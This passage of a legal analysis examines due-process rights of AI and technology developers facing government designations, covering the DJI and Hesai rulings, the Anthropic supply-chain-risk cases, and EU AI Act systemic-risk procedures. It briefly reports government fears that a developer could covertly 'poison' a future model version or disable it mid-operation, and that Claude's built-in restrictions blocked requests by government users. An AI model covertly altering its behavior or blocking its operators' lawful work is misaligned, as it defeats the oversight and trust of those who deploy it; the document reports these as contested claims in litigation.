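DJI, a drone manufacturer, has been on the list since October 2022. The secretary gave it no warning before that listing or before relisting it in January 2024 and January 2025. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, which the D.C. Circuit decided on August 14, 2026, the company relied only on broad preclusion. It said that two major customers had stopped buying from it and that a number of states had banned their agencies from using its drones. The court accepted that DJI might have lost some business because of the listing. But DJI said it was still the market leader after years on the list, and the court cited testimony that it held 90 percent of the global consumer market.

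DJI mentioned that the law barred it from Defense Department contracts, but it never argued that this exclusion was enough by itself, so the court treated the point as forfeited.

DJI also raised three objections under the Administrative Procedure Act, and the court rejected two of them. The secretary had found that DJI knowingly received help from the Chinese government, because a state planning agency had recognized it as a "National Enterprise Technology Center". A news article said that such centers enjoy subsidies and tax breaks. DJI answered that the article did not show it had received any. The court let the secretary infer that it had, and gave no weight to a flat denial that appeared only in a brief by DJI's lawyers. A developer that disputes a test result should therefore put its engineers' evidence in the administrative record, if the agency gives it the chance.

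DJI then complained that the secretary had not listed Volkswagen, Nissan and Nokia Bell, which it said had the same status. The court held that an agency must explain a difference in treatment when it departs from a position it has already taken, and nothing suggested that the secretary had ever considered those three companies. A developer whose main defense is that rival models can do the same things would therefore probably have to show that the agency had examined a similar rival model and decided not to designate it.

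DJI won on its last objection. Both sides agreed that the secretary had to make a separate finding that DJI "contributes" to the Chinese defense industrial base, and the court assumed without deciding that they were right. The secretary's report had a section on this, but he redacted everything except the heading in the public version. The district court upheld the finding without reading the classified version, relying on the government lawyers' arguments and facts from other parts of the report. The D.C. Circuit reversed on this point because, under the *Chenery* principle, a court may uphold an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency itself gave.

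The D.C. Circuit remanded the case to the district court, not to the secretary. The district judge may now examine the classified record and decide whether to uphold the finding. The judge may also decide "whether and to what extent" DJI or its lawyers may have some form of access to that record. The D.C. Circuit did not require either step and left DJI on the list, and the redacted pages may turn out to justify the finding.

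#### Hesai: exclusion from contracts was enough

Hesai makes laser sensors for driver-assistance systems and autonomous vehicles. The secretary listed the company in January 2024, and it sued in May. That October, he withdrew the listing and immediately relisted the company on additional grounds, with evidence he had not shown it beforehand.

In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, decided by the D.C. Circuit on August 18, 2026, Hesai succeeded with an argument DJI had forfeited. The government objected that Hesai had not named any contract or grant it meant to seek. The court said Hesai did not have to, because what it had lost was the right to be considered on the same terms as everyone else. The court left open what would happen if a company had disavowed any interest in government work, or if the work was remote from its business. A developer that thinks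 it may be designated should therefore be careful about announcing that it will never work for the government.

The secretary therefore owed Hesai notice of the unclassified material he intended to use, and a meaningful chance to respond, before he made the listing final. A written exchange can satisfy this requirement, which lawyers call pre-deprivation process. The court took the rule from two cases about groups that the State Department had designated as foreign terrorist organizations, the more important being *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State* (2001). The court had also applied the rule to a presidential order in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014).

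The government argued that national security justified hearing from companies only after designating them, since a company with advance warning could spin off assets or hide its ownership. The court wanted a "particularized" explanation of how Hesai would do that, given that it was publicly traded and already knew the secretary was scrutinizing it. The court contrasted Hesai's situation with a case in which the Supreme Court had let officials seize a yacht without notice because the owner could have moved or hidden it.

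The government could have better facts in an AI case. If a developer seemed likely to publish its model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) when warned of a restriction, the warning could defeat the order's purpose, and published weights are even harder to recover than a yacht. But officials would need evidence about the particular developer. A company that earns its money by selling access to a model on its own servers has little reason to give the model away.

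#### When a missing hearing counts as harmless

The district court had avoided the constitutional question by holding that any violation was harmless because Hesai had not shown that the missing procedure hurt its case. Such arguments often succeed, since a party challenging an agency's decision normally has to show that the error was harmful, as the Supreme Court held in *Shinseki v. Sanders* (2009).

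The D.C. Circuit reversed. The court said that an agency's complete failure to follow a required procedure is not harmless if there is "any uncertainty at all" about its effect. Hesai had been unable to answer the unclassified evidence before the decision, and the second listing differed from the first in important respects, so the court could not presume that a reply would have changed nothing.

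This helps developers considerably, because a company that has never seen a test can hardly say what flaws it would have found. But the secretary had given Hesai no procedure at all. An official who sent a developer a summary of the test and allowed two days for a reply could argue much more convincingly that any shortcoming in the procedure did no harm.

When Hesai won, the court ordered the secretary to follow the proper procedure but left the listing in force in the meantime, as it had in the terrorism cases. By then he had also put the company on the June 2026 list. A developer could likewise win its case and still be unable to sell its model while the agency reconsidered.

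After these two rulings, the first question is whether a capability designation triggers a rule that automatically excludes the developer from something. The NSA's label triggers no such rule, so the developer would have to prove broad preclusion, which DJI could not do even after years of being publicly called a military company.

### Whether a developer can lose a model it has not released

A government lawyer defending a ban on releasing a new model would probably first argue that the developer has not lost anything yet. Mark and Scher think courts are unlikely to find a protected interest in developing a model that does not exist. However, they warn that the money a developer spends before training could create an expectation of such an interest, and they advise lawmakers to specify at which stage an entitlement begins.

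The advice is good, but the argument from spending looks weak. Roth would have had no claim to another year's work even if he had bought a house near the university. A developer's spending shows how badly it wants to release the model, but not that any law or agreement entitles it to do so.

The developer has a stronger case once the model exists, because the developer may then hold copyright in the code and trade secrets in the weights. The government could fairly reply that the developer keeps this property under a ban on release. But if the developer has signed contracts to supply the model, the ban directly prevents it from performing them, which is more serious than a fall in its share price.

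The developer can also argue that the order deprives it of liberty. No federal law requires permission to release a model, so an order blocking a launch singles out one company and forbids it from doing something otherwise lawful, rather than denying it a license. The court in *Old Dominion* counted the freedom to make contracts and carry on a business among companies' liberties. The government's best answer is that this freedom protects a trade, not every product within it, so a developer that can still sell its older models has not lost its trade. The stigma-plus cases lean toward the government on this point. Courts have not settled the question for AI models, and a developer with a signed supply contract has a safer claim than one with only a launch date.

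A licensing law like the MONITOR Act would give developers a clearer decision to challenge, but it could weaken their constitutional claim. If nobody may release an advanced model without approval, the developer of a new model can only hope to get it. Whether the developer has a protected entitlement to approval would depend largely on the law's wording. The Supreme Court said in *Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005) that a benefit is not a protected entitlement if officials may grant or deny it at their discretion. A law under which officials "shall" approve any model that passes specified tests would give the developer a basis for a claim, while one under which they "may" approve it probably would not.

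Mark and Scher also suggest that licenses should lapse unless the developer renews them, so that the government does not grant an indefinite entitlement. Every renewal would then resemble Roth's case. Officials could let a successful product's license expire, and the Constitution might not require them to give a reason.

### How much procedure the government owes

If the developer does have a protected interest, the court moves on to the amount of procedure. The test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). A state agency reviewed the medical file of a man named Eldridge, who received federal disability benefits, and told him by letter that he no longer appeared to be disabled. He disagreed in writing, and the payments stopped. Eldridge said he should have had a full hearing with witnesses first. The Court weighed three factors:

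1. the private interest at stake
2. the risk that the existing procedure will produce a mistake, and the probable value of any additional safeguard
3. the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of that safeguard

Eldridge lost. The Court thought a hearing with witnesses would add little, because decisions about disability usually depend on doctors' reports, X-rays and laboratory results, which people can discuss adequately in writing. Test scores and computer logs are similar, so a developer is unlikely to get a trial-type hearing before a restriction takes effect. But the Court also relied on the agency's practice of giving people in Eldridge's position a tentative finding, its reasons and a summary of the evidence, and letting their representatives see the whole file. A written procedure is much less fair to a developer that has not seen the documents.

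#### A worked example

Suppose a developer has finished a model called Heron and signed contracts to supply it. Ten days before launch, a federal agency runs a secret cyber test on Heron and bars its release indefinitely, saying only that the score exceeded the threshold. The developer asks for a summary of the test and three days to reply in writing.

The private interest is substantial. Eldridge would have received full back payments if he had won, but a developer generally cannot recover lost sales from the federal government, and competitors may overtake its model while it waits. The length of the restriction also matters. The D.C. Circuit said in *Horne Brothers v. Laird* (1972) that the government could suspend a contractor from bidding for up to a month without hearing from it. The Commerce Department could cite that case to defend the June controls, which lasted 18 days. Anthropic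 could answer that a suspended contractor misses new business, while Anthropic had to switch off products people were already using.

The risk of error is easy to underestimate. Suppose the test catches nine in ten dangerous models and wrongly flags one in ten safe ones. If ten of every hundred models are dangerous, the agency will flag nine dangerous models and nine safe ones, so half its orders will be mistakes. A government lawyer could also accurately say that the agency wrongly restricts only 9 percent of the models it tests. The parties in *Mathews* similarly disagreed about how to measure error. Officials reversed 58.6 percent of the decisions that people appealed past the first review, but only 12.2 percent of all denials, or 3.3 percent excluding mistakes that the first review had corrected. The Court considered these figures relevant but not controlling.

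The court would then ask how much a reply would help. Suppose developers could expose six of the nine mistakes, perhaps by showing that the test environment had leaked the answers. Allowing a reply would prevent a mistaken ban in six of every eighteen cases, or one in three. If a mistaken ban costs the developer $30 million, the reply is worth an average of $10 million per order. A few days of work by the agency's engineers would cost far less. In *Old Dominion*, where officials could have sent the dairy company the report they were already sending to Yokohama, the court thought notice would be no burden.

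Urgency can reverse the result. Heron is not yet on sale, so a three-day exchange before the launch exposes the public to very little danger. Suppose instead that Heron is already public and someone has demonstrated a working attack. If three more days of access carried a 1 percent chance of $2 billion in damage, the expected harm would be $20 million, twice the value of the reply. The agency would then be justified in restricting the model first and hearing from the company promptly afterwards. Mark and Scher point out that the Supreme Court has let officials seize diseased food without a prior hearing, and they expect courts to treat dangerous AI the same way in a real emergency.

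Judges do not do these calculations, and nobody would have reliable figures for them. But the example shows an awkward feature of the law. A developer's claim to a protected interest is weakest before it releases a model, which is also when the government can most easily give it a hearing.

Officials who claim urgency can expect questions about their own delays. The district judge in the General Electric case found that the EPA took an average of eight years to issue an order after identifying a hazardous site, and concluded that the agency had no special need to act fast. The appeals court never reached the balancing of interests, so the judge's conclusion is not much of a precedent, but a developer can reasonably ask when the agency got its test result and what it has done since. The 30 days of early access under Executive Order 14409 would normally leave enough time to give the developer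 three days to reply.

On this analysis, Heron's developer has a good claim to a short written exchange before the ban takes effect. A bare statement that the score was too high would not give the developer much to answer. But the rule in *Hesai* covers only unclassified evidence, so an agency that has classified its entire benchmark may have to hand over almost nothing.

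## How two American courts judged the designations of Anthropic

In August and September 2026, two federal courts reached opposite results on whether the government had acted lawfully in shutting Anthropic out of defense work. The Defense Department, which the government now calls the Department of War, had labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop two limits on how the military could use Claude. Neither case concerned a capability designation, because the department did not claim that Claude was too capable. Three days before he announced the designation, Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company that the model had "exquisite capabilities".

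Anthropic asked both courts for notice, the evidence and a chance to answer, which a developer facing a capability designation would also want. Officials replied that national security justified acting first. The Commerce Department could make the same argument about its June letter.

### From contract talks to two lawsuits

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of the facts. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In fall 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept a contract term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

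On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. He said that otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused on February 26.

In a social media post the next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the department to designate the company, that no military contractor could do any business with it, and that the decision was "final."

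The paperwork came afterwards, starting on Monday, March 2, when Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract, wrote a four-page memorandum on the risk. The next day, Hegseth signed formal determinations under two statutes. Anthropic received notice of both designations on March 4 and sued in two courts on March 9. It did not receive the determination under the second statute until March 19, according to the brief Anthropic (2026) filed in Washington.

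The department also sent its supporting materials that day, and Anthropic responded to them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Hegseth refused to reconsider on June 3, and Anthropic informed the court in Washington on June 4. Miller (2026) reported in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* that the company complained the government should have told it sooner. By then the exclusion had been in force for three months.

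### What the two statutes require

The government designated Anthropic under two statutes, and Anthropic had to sue twice because Congress sends challenges under the newer one to a single court. The older statute, which Lin's order sets out, is section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code. The newer one, which the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) describes, is section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

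| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage an information-technology product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What officials must find in writing | The exclusion is necessary, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
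| Who must hear about it | Committees of Congress, with a discussion of the less intrusive measures considered | The supplier, with an opportunity to respond before the determination |
| Where the supplier can sue | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit only, within 60 days of notification |

Section 4713 has a shortened procedure for urgent cases. If the head of the agency determines that an urgent national security interest requires immediate action, the agency may "temporarily delay" the notice. It must then give notice and an opportunity to respond as soon as practicable after dealing with the urgent interest, so the supplier can respond only after the exclusion has taken effect.

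Section 3252 has no such exception because it does not require advance notice to the supplier. It relies on checks inside the government, and the department's regulations add a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Any right Anthropic had to be heard before a designation under section 3252 therefore had to come from the Constitution. Section 4713 already gave the company a right to respond, and the dispute was about when it could exercise that right.

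### Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic

In March, Lin suspended the president's directive, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation with a preliminary injunction, which lasts while a case continues. On August 27, she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, including due process.

#### The missing hearing

Anthropic first had to show a protected interest. Lin found one under the stigma-plus doctrine because the government had officially branded the company an adversary of the United States and taken away its right to be considered for federal work. She relied on *Hesai*, which the D.C. Circuit had decided nine days earlier.

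The government objected that Anthropic's revenue had kept growing in the spring. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was protecting the company by then. Unlike DJI, Anthropic could also cite an official exclusion.

Lin accepted that Anthropic knew the government disliked its contract terms and had heard Hegseth threaten the designation. But Anthropic learned the factual basis for calling it a risk only through the lawsuit, so it had no earlier chance to dispute that basis.

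Michael warned in his memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". The company's chief science officer and its head of public-sector work said in sworn statements that it could do neither, because Anthropic has no access to a version of Claude once it is running on the department's systems. To change anything, the company has to train a new model, which the department and outside cloud providers test before anyone uses it.

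The government offered no evidence against this, but argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version in ways that are hard to detect. Lin replied that the department decides when to install a new version, so this danger could not explain why the department had no time to hear from the company in March. She concluded that Anthropic could easily have cleared up the misunderstanding if the department had shown it the memorandum first.

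The government's concern about future versions deserves more credit than the claim about a remote shutdown. Nobody can fully inspect a large AI model, and testing can miss behavior that appears only in rare conditions, so a military customer has to trust its supplier to some extent. Joel Thayer, a fellow at the America First Policy Institute who filed a brief supporting the government, argues similarly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the department to buy from someone else, but a much weaker reason to withhold a four-page memorandum until after the decision.

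Lin said that section 3252 designations without advance notice will often be constitutional, either because there is a real emergency or because the target is a foreign actor with no due-process rights. But Anthropic was an American company that did a lot of business with the federal government, and the department had shown no emergency. Secrecy could not explain the lack of notice either, since the government had filed its whole administrative record on the court's public docket.

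#### Skipped steps and changing reasons

Lin wrote that the department conceded procedural errors but called them harmless. The statute requires a reasoned judgment that no less intrusive measure would do, but she found only boilerplate sentences asserting this. Hegseth's six identical letters to congressional committees did not discuss the alternatives. The regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, whose job was research and engineering, had written it. He said that reorganizations had moved the work to his office, but the department had not shown that it had amended the regulations.

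Lin did not consider these errors harmless. The government had stressed Hegseth's "commitment to his course of action", but she pointed out that his commitment was based on the information he had, and that he might have changed his mind with better information.

Lin also held that the designation failed on its substance. Section 3252 is aimed at covert acts such as hidden malicious code, and Anthropic had refused the contract term openly. The department's remaining worry was that an IT supplier could put something harmful into an update, but many suppliers could do that. Lin found that only Anthropic's questions and its public criticism distinguished it from them.

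The timing suggested to the judge that officials had written their justification to fit the announcement. Michael finished his memorandum one business day after Hegseth's post, and the designation came a day later. In a Supreme Court case that the government cited, the agency had taken six weeks to reconsider its position. The government's explanation then changed. On March 17 Michael declared that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but his second declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from updates. On March 4, the day after the designation, he had told Amodei in an email about the contract, "I think we are very close here."

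Lin held that the designation was arbitrary and that the government had violated the First Amendment by acting mainly to punish the company for its public criticism.

Part of Lin's ruling helps a developer who cannot tell whether an announcement is a decision. She held that Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic was final agency action, even though he had issued it on social media, because it came from the head of the department, applied immediately and left no room for refusal. The government admitted that no statute authorized the ban but argued that Hegseth could not have meant it literally. Lin thought it "a close call" whether the sentence ordering the designation was also final, and she did not need to decide.

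#### What Anthropic won

In *Hesai* the company won but stayed on the list. The government asked Lin for a similar outcome, to keep the designation in force while the department corrected its mistakes. She refused because the department had made substantive as well as procedural errors, and because it had not shown that her preliminary injunction had caused any harm in five months. She decided to set aside both the designation and Hegseth's directive.

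She also granted a permanent injunction, because setting aside the department's actions would not stop other agencies from carrying out the president's directive. She denied the government's request for a seven-day pause. The department may still choose another AI supplier and end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

Anthropic did not win on every claim. Lin rejected its argument that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also ruled against it on one claim involving five agencies, including the Commerce Department, because the record did not show that the agencies had made a final decision to stop using Anthropic's products.

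### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the government

Lin's rulings did not affect the section 4713 exclusion. In March, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. The Pentagon answered that the designation was limited in scope and the request premature, according to *DOD Calls Anthropic's Supply Chain Risk Case Premature* (Lyskawa, 2026).

On April 8, the court refused an emergency stay of the designation. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military procurement during an active conflict, according to MLex's *Anthropic denied emergency stay of DoD supply chain risk designation* (2026). But it agreed to hear the case quickly.

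The description "relatively contained" can be reconciled with Anthropic's estimate in the California case that it could lose billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. That estimate covered all the government's measures together, and Lin had already suspended the widest of them, including the ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic.

#### Why the majority found the procedure fair

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the department had "ample support" for finding a risk. The court recounted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. A recent dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad had also left the department unsure that the model would work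 when needed.

Bot Mutiny reports how the majority answered Anthropic's main objections. When the company said it had no remote kill switch, the judges replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior by training each new version, and that the department cannot use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber". They also said the definition does not require a bad motive, because it "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

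Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Kelly Dunbar, Anthropic's lawyer, had argued that the department could simply stop buying Claude. The majority accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" with Anthropic instead of examining every contractor's use of the model. The government has a good argument here, because if it only stopped buying Claude directly, contractors could still build the model into the systems they supply.

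The first of Anthropic's two complaints about notice was that the department had improperly used section 4713's exception for urgent cases. According to Bot Mutiny, the court held that any such error was harmless. Anthropic had received the supporting materials on March 19 and responded, and Hegseth had turned the company down on June 3. Because Anthropic had "already mounted a failed challenge", it could not show that an earlier hearing would have helped.

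Anthropic's second complaint was that the Constitution required a hearing before the exclusion. The D.C. Circuit held that the department satisfied due process by promptly telling Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then giving the company a fair opportunity to contest it. According to Bot Mutiny, the need to move quickly justified doing this after the exclusion. Because this holding rests on urgency, an agency with no urgent reason to act should not be able to defend itself merely by offering reconsideration later.

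The case for urgency was stronger than Lin's ruling might suggest. The country was in an armed conflict, and the department had just argued with Anthropic over the use of Claude in an operation. Contractors could have kept building Claude into military systems while the two sides exchanged letters.

Anthropic's best reply is that the department was still relying on Claude. In its request for a stay, the company pointed out that officials wanted it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while barring contractors from using it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The department could answer that removing software safely takes time, and that a long phase-out does not make the risk small. That explains the six months, but it does not really explain why officials could not have sent Anthropic the memorandum on March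 2 and given it a few days to reply.

#### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought the statute did not authorize the exclusion. Bot Mutiny reports that she read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that the statute covers only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. On that reading, the statute does not cover a contractor's open enforcement of limits on how customers may use its product. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation.

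The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summarizes the dissent as arguing the opposite, that Anthropic did fall within the definition. That argument would have been a reason to join the majority, and it conflicts with both Bot Mutiny's quotations and Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). In the latter, the law professor Eugene Volokh writes that the dissenting judge did not reach the First Amendment claim because she found no statutory authority. Her reported disagreement was about the meaning of the statute, so a developer should be wary of citing her dissent as support for an earlier hearing.

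#### Where the cases stand

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words describe the threats it had in mind. The court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. For now, the section 4713 exclusion remains in force.

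In California, the government appealed Lin's preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit in April. Both sides then asked the Ninth Circuit to wait for the D.C. Circuit's ruling. Lin's August order gave Anthropic final relief against the section 3252 designation, but the company remains excluded under the other law.

### Where the courts actually disagree

The rulings differ partly because the courts applied different statutes. Lin applied a law about adversaries who subvert military systems, while the D.C. Circuit applied one about any person who manipulates a product. Bot Mutiny reports that the D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions under the narrower definition. An open refusal to change a contract could fall outside the first law but within the second.

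The courts also reviewed different actions. Lin reviewed the president's directive and Hegseth's ban on contractors, neither of which came with a hearing before or after. The section 4713 exclusion was narrower, and by September Anthropic had received the evidence, replied and been refused. The section 3252 designation was more like that exclusion, because its letter gave the company thirty days to appeal. The government told Lin that this was enough, but she held that a chance to appeal afterwards could not replace an earlier hearing without a strong justification for the delay.

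Deference to the department explains more of the gap between the two courts. Both reviewed reasons that came largely from Michael's memorandum. Lin compared its technical claims with the company's evidence and found no support for the most alarming one. The majority asked whether the department had enough reason to see a risk, and left the response to Hegseth. Judges have good reason to defer to the military on how much risk to accept in wartime. But whether a supplier can switch off an installed model is a factual question that engineers can answer without making any military judgment.

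The judges drew opposite conclusions about motive from much the same events, and the dates are consistent with both accounts. In the passage that Reason reprints, the majority noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without retaliation, and that the department gave it a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Officials acted only after the company refused the contract term. Lin answered the same argument by noting that the limits on Claude had also been in place for two years, and that nobody in the department had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public.

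All three judges who ruled on due process accepted that an emergency can postpone a hearing, but they disagreed about how specifically the government must prove the emergency. Lin required particular facts showing why the department could not wait, as the D.C. Circuit had in *Hesai*. Katsas and Rao found the need for speed sufficient in Anthropic's case, five weeks after their court had rejected a national-security argument for skipping notice to Hesai.

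The two D.C. Circuit rulings can be reconciled. Hesai had received no procedure, while Anthropic got a reconsideration that ended in a written refusal. The department was also using Anthropic's product in an active conflict. But government lawyers will now cite *Anthropic* whenever officials say they had to act fast, and developers will respond with *Hesai* whenever those officials cannot explain why.

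#### Whether reconsideration can replace an earlier hearing

The harmless-error holding could hurt developers by letting agencies skip the advance notice that a statute requires with almost no consequences. Suppose an agency designates a model without that notice and then invites the developer to seek reconsideration. If the developer succeeds, the agency withdraws the designation and there is little left to sue over. If the developer fails, the agency can argue that an earlier reply would have failed too.

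The majority's reasoning has practical appeal. If the court had ordered Hegseth to reconsider the same arguments, he would probably have rejected them again.

However, a refusal in June is weak evidence of what an official would have done in February. Hegseth had already told the public that his decision was final, and by June he was defending it in two courts. People seldom reverse a decision they have defended so publicly, even when the new evidence is good. The exclusion also applied throughout the 92 days between the determination and the refusal. A developer that won on reconsideration after three months would still have lost that time, which could be the most valuable period for a newly launched model.

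A developer in this position should probably still ask for reconsideration, because otherwise the agency will say that the developer passed up a fair opportunity. The developer can protect itself by stating in the request what it would have said before the decision and why that might have mattered more then. For example, it could point to a less drastic measure that was available only before customers began to leave. A court may still find the missing notice harmless, but it will have to address a specific claim of prejudice.

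### What carries over to a capability finding

Lin's ruling on the protected interest would apply fairly directly to a capability designation that barred a developer from federal contracts. The D.C. Circuit rejected Anthropic's claim because of the procedure the company had received, so officials would find little support in its ruling for arguing that an excluded developer is owed no procedure. Neither decision would help a developer much in challenging a label that doesn't exclude it from anything, like the NSA's.

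The mistake in Michael's memorandum is the kind that an official could easily make about a capability test. An evaluator might assume that a safeguard is missing from the released version, or that outsiders can fine-tune a model when only the developer can. The developer's engineers could correct either error in a one-page response. Anthropic's experience also shows the value of having people who know the technology make the correction, since Lin relied on detailed sworn statements from such executives. A developer that expects a designation could prepare similar statements before it launches the model.

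Officials can take a workable procedure from the D.C. Circuit's decision. When they cannot wait, they should record the reason at the time, tell the developer what they have found and why, hand over the supporting material, and answer its reply in writing. The department took 15 days after its notice to send the determination and another 76 to refuse reconsideration, and the majority still thought the procedure fair. An agency outside a military conflict would be unwise to count on a court accepting similar delays. It should also finish its analysis before anyone announces the result, because Lin treated the order of events in February and March as evidence that the stated reasons were not genuine.

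Other parts of the rulings apply poorly to capability findings. In both cases the government was partly acting as a customer, and customers are normally free to choose their suppliers. When the government stops a developer from selling a model to the public, it is acting as a regulator, and the order usually costs the developer more. A court would have less reason to accept a "clean break" from a regulator than from a buyer. But a developer disputing a test score will seldom have anything like Hegseth's posts to show that officials wanted to punish it, so it will have to win on the evidence about its model.

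Section 4713's right to respond would not help such a developer either, unless the agency was excluding its products from government procurement.

The evidence is likely to differ too. In California the government put its entire record on the public docket, and Lin noted that it had offered no proof that sensitive information prevented it from giving notice. An agency relying on a classified cyber benchmark could probably offer that proof. Lin's ruling does not settle how much such an agency must disclose about a test whose details are dangerous.

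## Answering a systemic-risk designation in the European Union

In the European Union, a developer can claim a right to be heard without having a protected interest, but the procedure depends on whether its model crosses the AI Act's compute threshold. If it does, the act lets the developer argue that the model should not count as a systemic risk. If the European Commission designates a model below the threshold, the act prescribes no hearing, so the developer has to rely on more general EU law.

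### Models above the compute threshold

Article 51 classifies a general-purpose model as presenting systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". The recital in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13*, a page from the law firm's online copy of the act, defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The act presumes that a model above the 10²⁵ compute threshold has them, and the European Commission's *Article 51* requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

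This classification applies without an official decision. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that its model will meet it. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, developers can know before training ends whether a model will meet the threshold, because they reserve computing power well ahead. A developer that commits on March 1 to a run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have to notify the Commission by about March 15, even if training lasts until the summer.

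This timing makes the right to object awkward to use. Article 52(2) lets the developer argue that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics, but the developer must submit those arguments with the notification. In March it has no finished model to test. The European Commission softens the rule in its published FAQ, where it says it may consider later information and refers to the developer's right to good administration.

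The most useful evidence is a comparison showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Safeguards generally do not help, because the Commission regards them as a way to manage a risk that the model still presents. Much of the argument over Fable 5 in June was about how well its safeguards worked, which would be mostly irrelevant in a European dispute over classification.

The Commission must reject a developer's arguments against designation if they are not good enough. Article 52 sets no deadline for its answer, and the duties for systemic-risk models apply in the meantime. Those duties end only when the Commission accepts the arguments, and acceptance is not retroactive, so even a developer that expects to win should comply while it waits. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual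 turnover, whichever is higher.

### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model behind the state of the art may still pose systemic risks through its reach, scalability or scaffolding (the software and tools around it).

The Commission may designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113* states that it can also designate a model whose developer was required to notify the Commission but did not.

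For a model below the threshold, the Commission has to find capabilities or an impact "equivalent" to those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII lists what it must take into account:

- the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time and energy
- the kinds of input and output, including specialized ones such as biological sequences
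- benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, with a presumption of high impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
- the number of registered end users

The annex sets no thresholds except the figure for business users, and it doesn't weight the criteria. The recital calls for an overall assessment, so a developer can object if the Commission relied on one benchmark and ignored everything else. However, the criteria need not all support the same conclusion. The Commission has said that autonomy or tool use can be decisive, which matters for small models that work well as agents.

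Article 52 provides no grace period before a designated developer's duties begin. A developer that has released its model as open source also loses its exemption from some of the act's documentation duties.

#### Asking for reassessment

Six months after the decision, a designated developer may ask the Commission to reassess the designation. The request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. The Commission must take the request into account but does not have to reassess. If it reassesses and keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again.

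This is a poor remedy for a developer that got no hearing. Suppose the Commission designated its model in March without asking its engineers, who already had evidence that a test was faulty. In September that evidence would not count as new, and the developer would have missed the roughly two-month deadline for asking the EU courts to annul the decision.

Reassessment is more likely to help a developer when other developers' models have advanced since the designation. The classification depends on how a model compares with the most advanced ones at a given time, so a model near the front in March may be well behind by September without having changed. A developer has a good argument that its rivals' progress is a new reason for reassessment, although the Commission could answer that a model's impact also depends on how many people use it.

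Article 52(5) gives an express right to reassessment only to developers that the Commission designated under Article 52(4). A developer that crossed the compute threshold and lost its argument under Article 52(2) has no such right. The Commission says its decision may set conditions for reassessment, so the developer should ask for such conditions in its notification.

### What the Commission has done so far

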